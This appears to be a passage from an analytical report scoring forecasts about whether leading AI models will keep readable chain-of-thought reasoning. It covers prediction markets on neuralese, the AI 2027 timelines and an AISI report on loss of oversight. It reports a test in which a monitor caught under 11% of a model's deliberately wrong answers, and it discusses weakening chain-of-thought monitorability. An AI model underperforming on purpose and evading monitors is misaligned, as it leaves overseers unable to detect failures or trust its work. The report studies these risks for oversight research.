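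The other two questions, both on Manifold, are about encoded reasoning. *By what date will encoded reasoning via linguistic drift be demonstrated* requires a language that goes beyond common abbreviations or switching between languages, and that readers could not reconstruct from the text itself. *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated* requires concepts that help the model reason but that human experts can't follow. Astra's compressed phrases fall well short of either requirement.

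| Question | Date of price | Traders | By January 2027 | By January 2028 | Last date asked about | Would Astra count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one leading model uses neuralese | December 14, 2025 | 7 | 38% | 54% | 87% by January 2030 | Probably not |
| All leading models use neuralese | December 15, 2025 | 2 | 34% | 55% | 69% by January 2030 | Not by itself |
| The best model reasons in latent space | April 19, 2026 | 16 | 39% | 57% | 65% by January 2029 | Probably, if it is the best model |
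| Reasoning drifts into an unreadable language | October 30, 2025 | 2 | 48% | 58% | 79% by January 2030 | No |
| Reasoning uses alien concepts | May 9, 2026 | 2 | 24% | 26% | 34% by January 2030 | No |
| People can't follow a leading model's thinking | February 1, 2026 | 22 | Not asked | Not asked | 70% by the end of 2030 | Probably not |

### How much the prices are worth

So few people traded in these markets that some of the prices contradict each other. At the end of October 2025, Manifold's price was 34% for all leading models using neuralese by January 2027, in a market with one trader, and 28% for at least one doing so, in a market with three. The first can't be more likely than the second. By mid-December the prices for January 2027 were consistent, but those for January 2028 were still inconsistent, at 55% for all leading models and 54% for at least one.

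The prices also moved a lot when a few people joined. The price for at least one neuralese model by January 2027 rose from 28% to 38% in six weeks as the number of traders went from three to seven. The price for the question about the end of 2030 fell from 86% on Manifold in November 2025, with 20 traders, to 70% by February, with 22. All of these prices predate Astra's release.

A somewhat larger group answered *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of placing bets. In August 2025, 13 forecasters had a median date of June 19, 2027, with the middle half of their probability between September 2026 and September 2028. By mid-November, there were 49 forecasters and the estimate had moved to December 1, 2027. This is close to the even odds on Manifold, although the two groups may have overlapped and read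 the same arguments.

### Scoring the forecasts

A common way to score a probability is to square the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In mid-December 2025, 45 traders on Manifold gave a 3% chance that the best model would be reasoning in latent space in January 2026. It wasn't, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0009, where 0 is perfect, but predicting the next few weeks is easy. The 22% chance of at least one neuralese model by July 2026 scores 0.05, and the 43% chance of an unreadable language by the same date scores 0.18. Neither happened, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. In Manifold's *SOTA AI at EOY 2026 a reasoning model?*, six traders gave a 94% chance that a leading system would still be a reasoning model at the end of 2026.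 With less than a month left, they are almost certain to be right.

The result of the lower-bar market on latent reasoning depends on how its creator reads the rules. The price for January 2027 was 39%, which scores 0.37 (worse than a coin toss) if Astra counts and 0.15 if it doesn't. Because this difference comes only from how the rules are read, the score is little evidence of how well the traders understood AI.

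The March 2027 date in *AI 2027* is still three months away. When news of Astra's design came out, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, called it an example of AI moving faster than the scenario predicted. After Pachocki's clarification, Larsen wrote that the design was less bad than feared because it seemed to add only a little depth. Astra therefore doesn't show that the prediction came true early.

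Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of AI progress were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. If new architectures also came at that pace, the scenario's 23 months to neuralese would become 31 to 35 months, and it would arrive between November 2027 and March 2028. But there is no strong reason to expect architectures to follow that pace, because a single company's decision can bring one forward or delay it.

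Lunt's prediction about text reasoning is on course, with a year to go. But the main reason for it turned out to be wrong, since language models did not plateau. The second reason has held up better, because recurrent models are still awkward to train, although researchers have made progress with them.

### The feature weakened instead of vanishing

All of these questions are about whether models have changed in kind, for example by adopting neuralese or an unreadable language. They don't cover how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, or how often a monitor catches it misbehaving. A trader could correctly predict that the best model would still write out its reasoning without foreseeing that, in one test, a specialized monitor would catch less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers.

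In September 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that apparently nobody had predicted such a large decline. In March of that year, even OpenAI's researchers had thought that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk at that time. Six months later, Astra showed far more of this control.

Mowshowitz also predicted that, if the decline comes only from models becoming more capable, chain-of-thought monitoring is unlikely to survive another year (until about September 2027) without active improvement, and might not last six months (until about March 2027). Mowshowitz suspected that something besides capability had contributed, and hoped so, because developers could then fix it. But in the same post, Mowshowitz also wrote, without that condition, that within a year monitoring very probably won't be able to do the job that developers now rely on it for.

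It is too early to score this forecast, and "survive" could mean several things. If monitors a year from now still catch sabotage but miss deliberate underperformance, as in Astra's tests, both sides could claim to be right. In November, OpenAI made a vaguer forecast that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale, without giving a date or amount.

A market on a measured quantity would avoid much of this. Sheffield and colleagues' version of opaque serial depth is a number rather than a yes-or-no judgment, so forecasters could estimate the chance that a leading model will exceed ten times GPT-4's depth by January 2028. Astra's loops would then move a model slightly closer to the threshold, and nobody would need to argue about definitions. Forecasters could do the same for no-CoT time horizons. But someone would have to verify the numbers, and companies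 publish few of them.

### What AISI's experts expected

The *Loss of Oversight* report contains the broadest set of judgments. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from leading developers, governments, nonprofits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. Their central finding is that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes effectively.

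The report rates each way that oversight could degrade for likelihood and severity. The ratings are the AISI team's own judgments, informed by interviews with experts. Taylor explains that "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The highest severity means the problem would substantially compromise a source of oversight, with no clear fallback.

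Suppose five such problems each had a 60% chance of occurring and were independent. The chance of avoiding all five would be 0.4^5, or about 1%. The real chance is higher because many of the problems share causes. For instance, if developers scale up training more slowly, several become less likely at once. Still, the number of possible problems helps explain how the team could be fairly confident that oversight will get worse while being unsure about any particular cause.

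The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant. According to AISI, they also disagreed about whether monitoring and controlling models' actions would be enough, and whether training a model to be honest in tests would make it honest in real use. Many thought that, with enough effort, honesty training could become a central part of oversight as models rely less on written reasoning.

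Seven months later, the general finding looks right, though in some respects too cautious. By December, AISI said that some of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening faster than it had anticipated. The experts' dispute about latent reasoning is still unresolved.

### Forecasts about memory and human text

Forecasts about the other two features are harder to find and to score. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a leading company is updating its model's weights continuously by March 2027. In March 2026, a year before that date, Cursor began releasing new weights for Composer, a specialized coding model, as often as every five hours. No leading laboratory has said that it does this with its main models. The prediction may have come true early in a small product, or inside a laboratory where outsiders can't see it.

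Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025), a collection of many questions with 248 traders in total, includes a question about "a significant advance in continual learning". To qualify, a model has to remember facts or skills over a long period as a person would, without the glaring memory errors that AI agents were making in late 2025. One trader complained that it was unclear how to tell when a model had met this standard. The standard also doesn't distinguish between lessons stored as text and lessons stored in weights, so an agent that kept excellent notes might meet it.

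For pretraining, the closest thing to a dated forecast is a 2024 estimate that developers would run out of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The estimate covers the supply of text, not how developers will use it. They could run out of new text and still start every model by training it on the old text, or they could have plenty left and still let reinforcement learning dominate behavior.

### Counting towards a milestone instead of a date

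It may be better to measure how long these features last by milestones in AI development than by calendar dates. Overseers most need readable reasoning while AI systems are capable enough to be dangerous and people don't yet have better ways to check them. Schulz wanted the markets to show whether reasoning models would stay dominant until developers could no longer argue that their models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. AISI's ratings also use a milestone, the full automation of AI research, as their endpoint instead of a year.

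The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, says that an automated coder exists once a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

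The large change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a researcher would be so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before November, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The main evidence for the new forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If the central estimate is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

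If neuralese had also come five months early, it would have arrived in October 2026. Relative to AI's contribution to research, readable reasoning has therefore already lasted longer than in the scenario, but only by a couple of months. In late 2025, forecasters expected neuralese around the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo's median for even an automated coder was two years after that. Forecasts now put neuralese and a superhuman AI researcher in the same year.

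A rough calculation shows how much the milestone matters. The prices for at least one neuralese model were 38% by January 2027 and 54% by January 2028. If none has appeared by the first date, the chance of one during 2027 is (54 − 38)/(100 − 38), or about 26%. This is close to the 31% chance from the age-based rule that readable reasoning ends within a year. Suppose the risk stays at 26% a year, starting now:

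| AI reaches the milestone in | Chance that no leading model uses neuralese before then |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | 80% |
| The end of 2028 | 54% |
| May 2033 | 15% |

The last date was Metaculus' December 2025 estimate of when artificial general intelligence would arrive, as quoted on Manifold. The estimate is a year old and for a different milestone, but it shows how much longer readable reasoning would have to last if AI progressed slowly. If the risk of losing it depended only on how much time passed, faster AI progress would make readable reasoning more likely to last until the milestone.

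But the risk probably depends on research too. In *AI 2027*, automated researchers come first and then help invent neuralese. Real automated researchers could likewise work on the training problems that have held back recurrent models. If their help doubled the risk from now on, the chance of reaching September 2027 without a neuralese model would fall from 80% to 64%. If it quadrupled the risk, the chance would fall to 41%. Readable reasoning could also last until AI takes over the research and end soon afterwards, a possibility that AISI's ratings would not cover.
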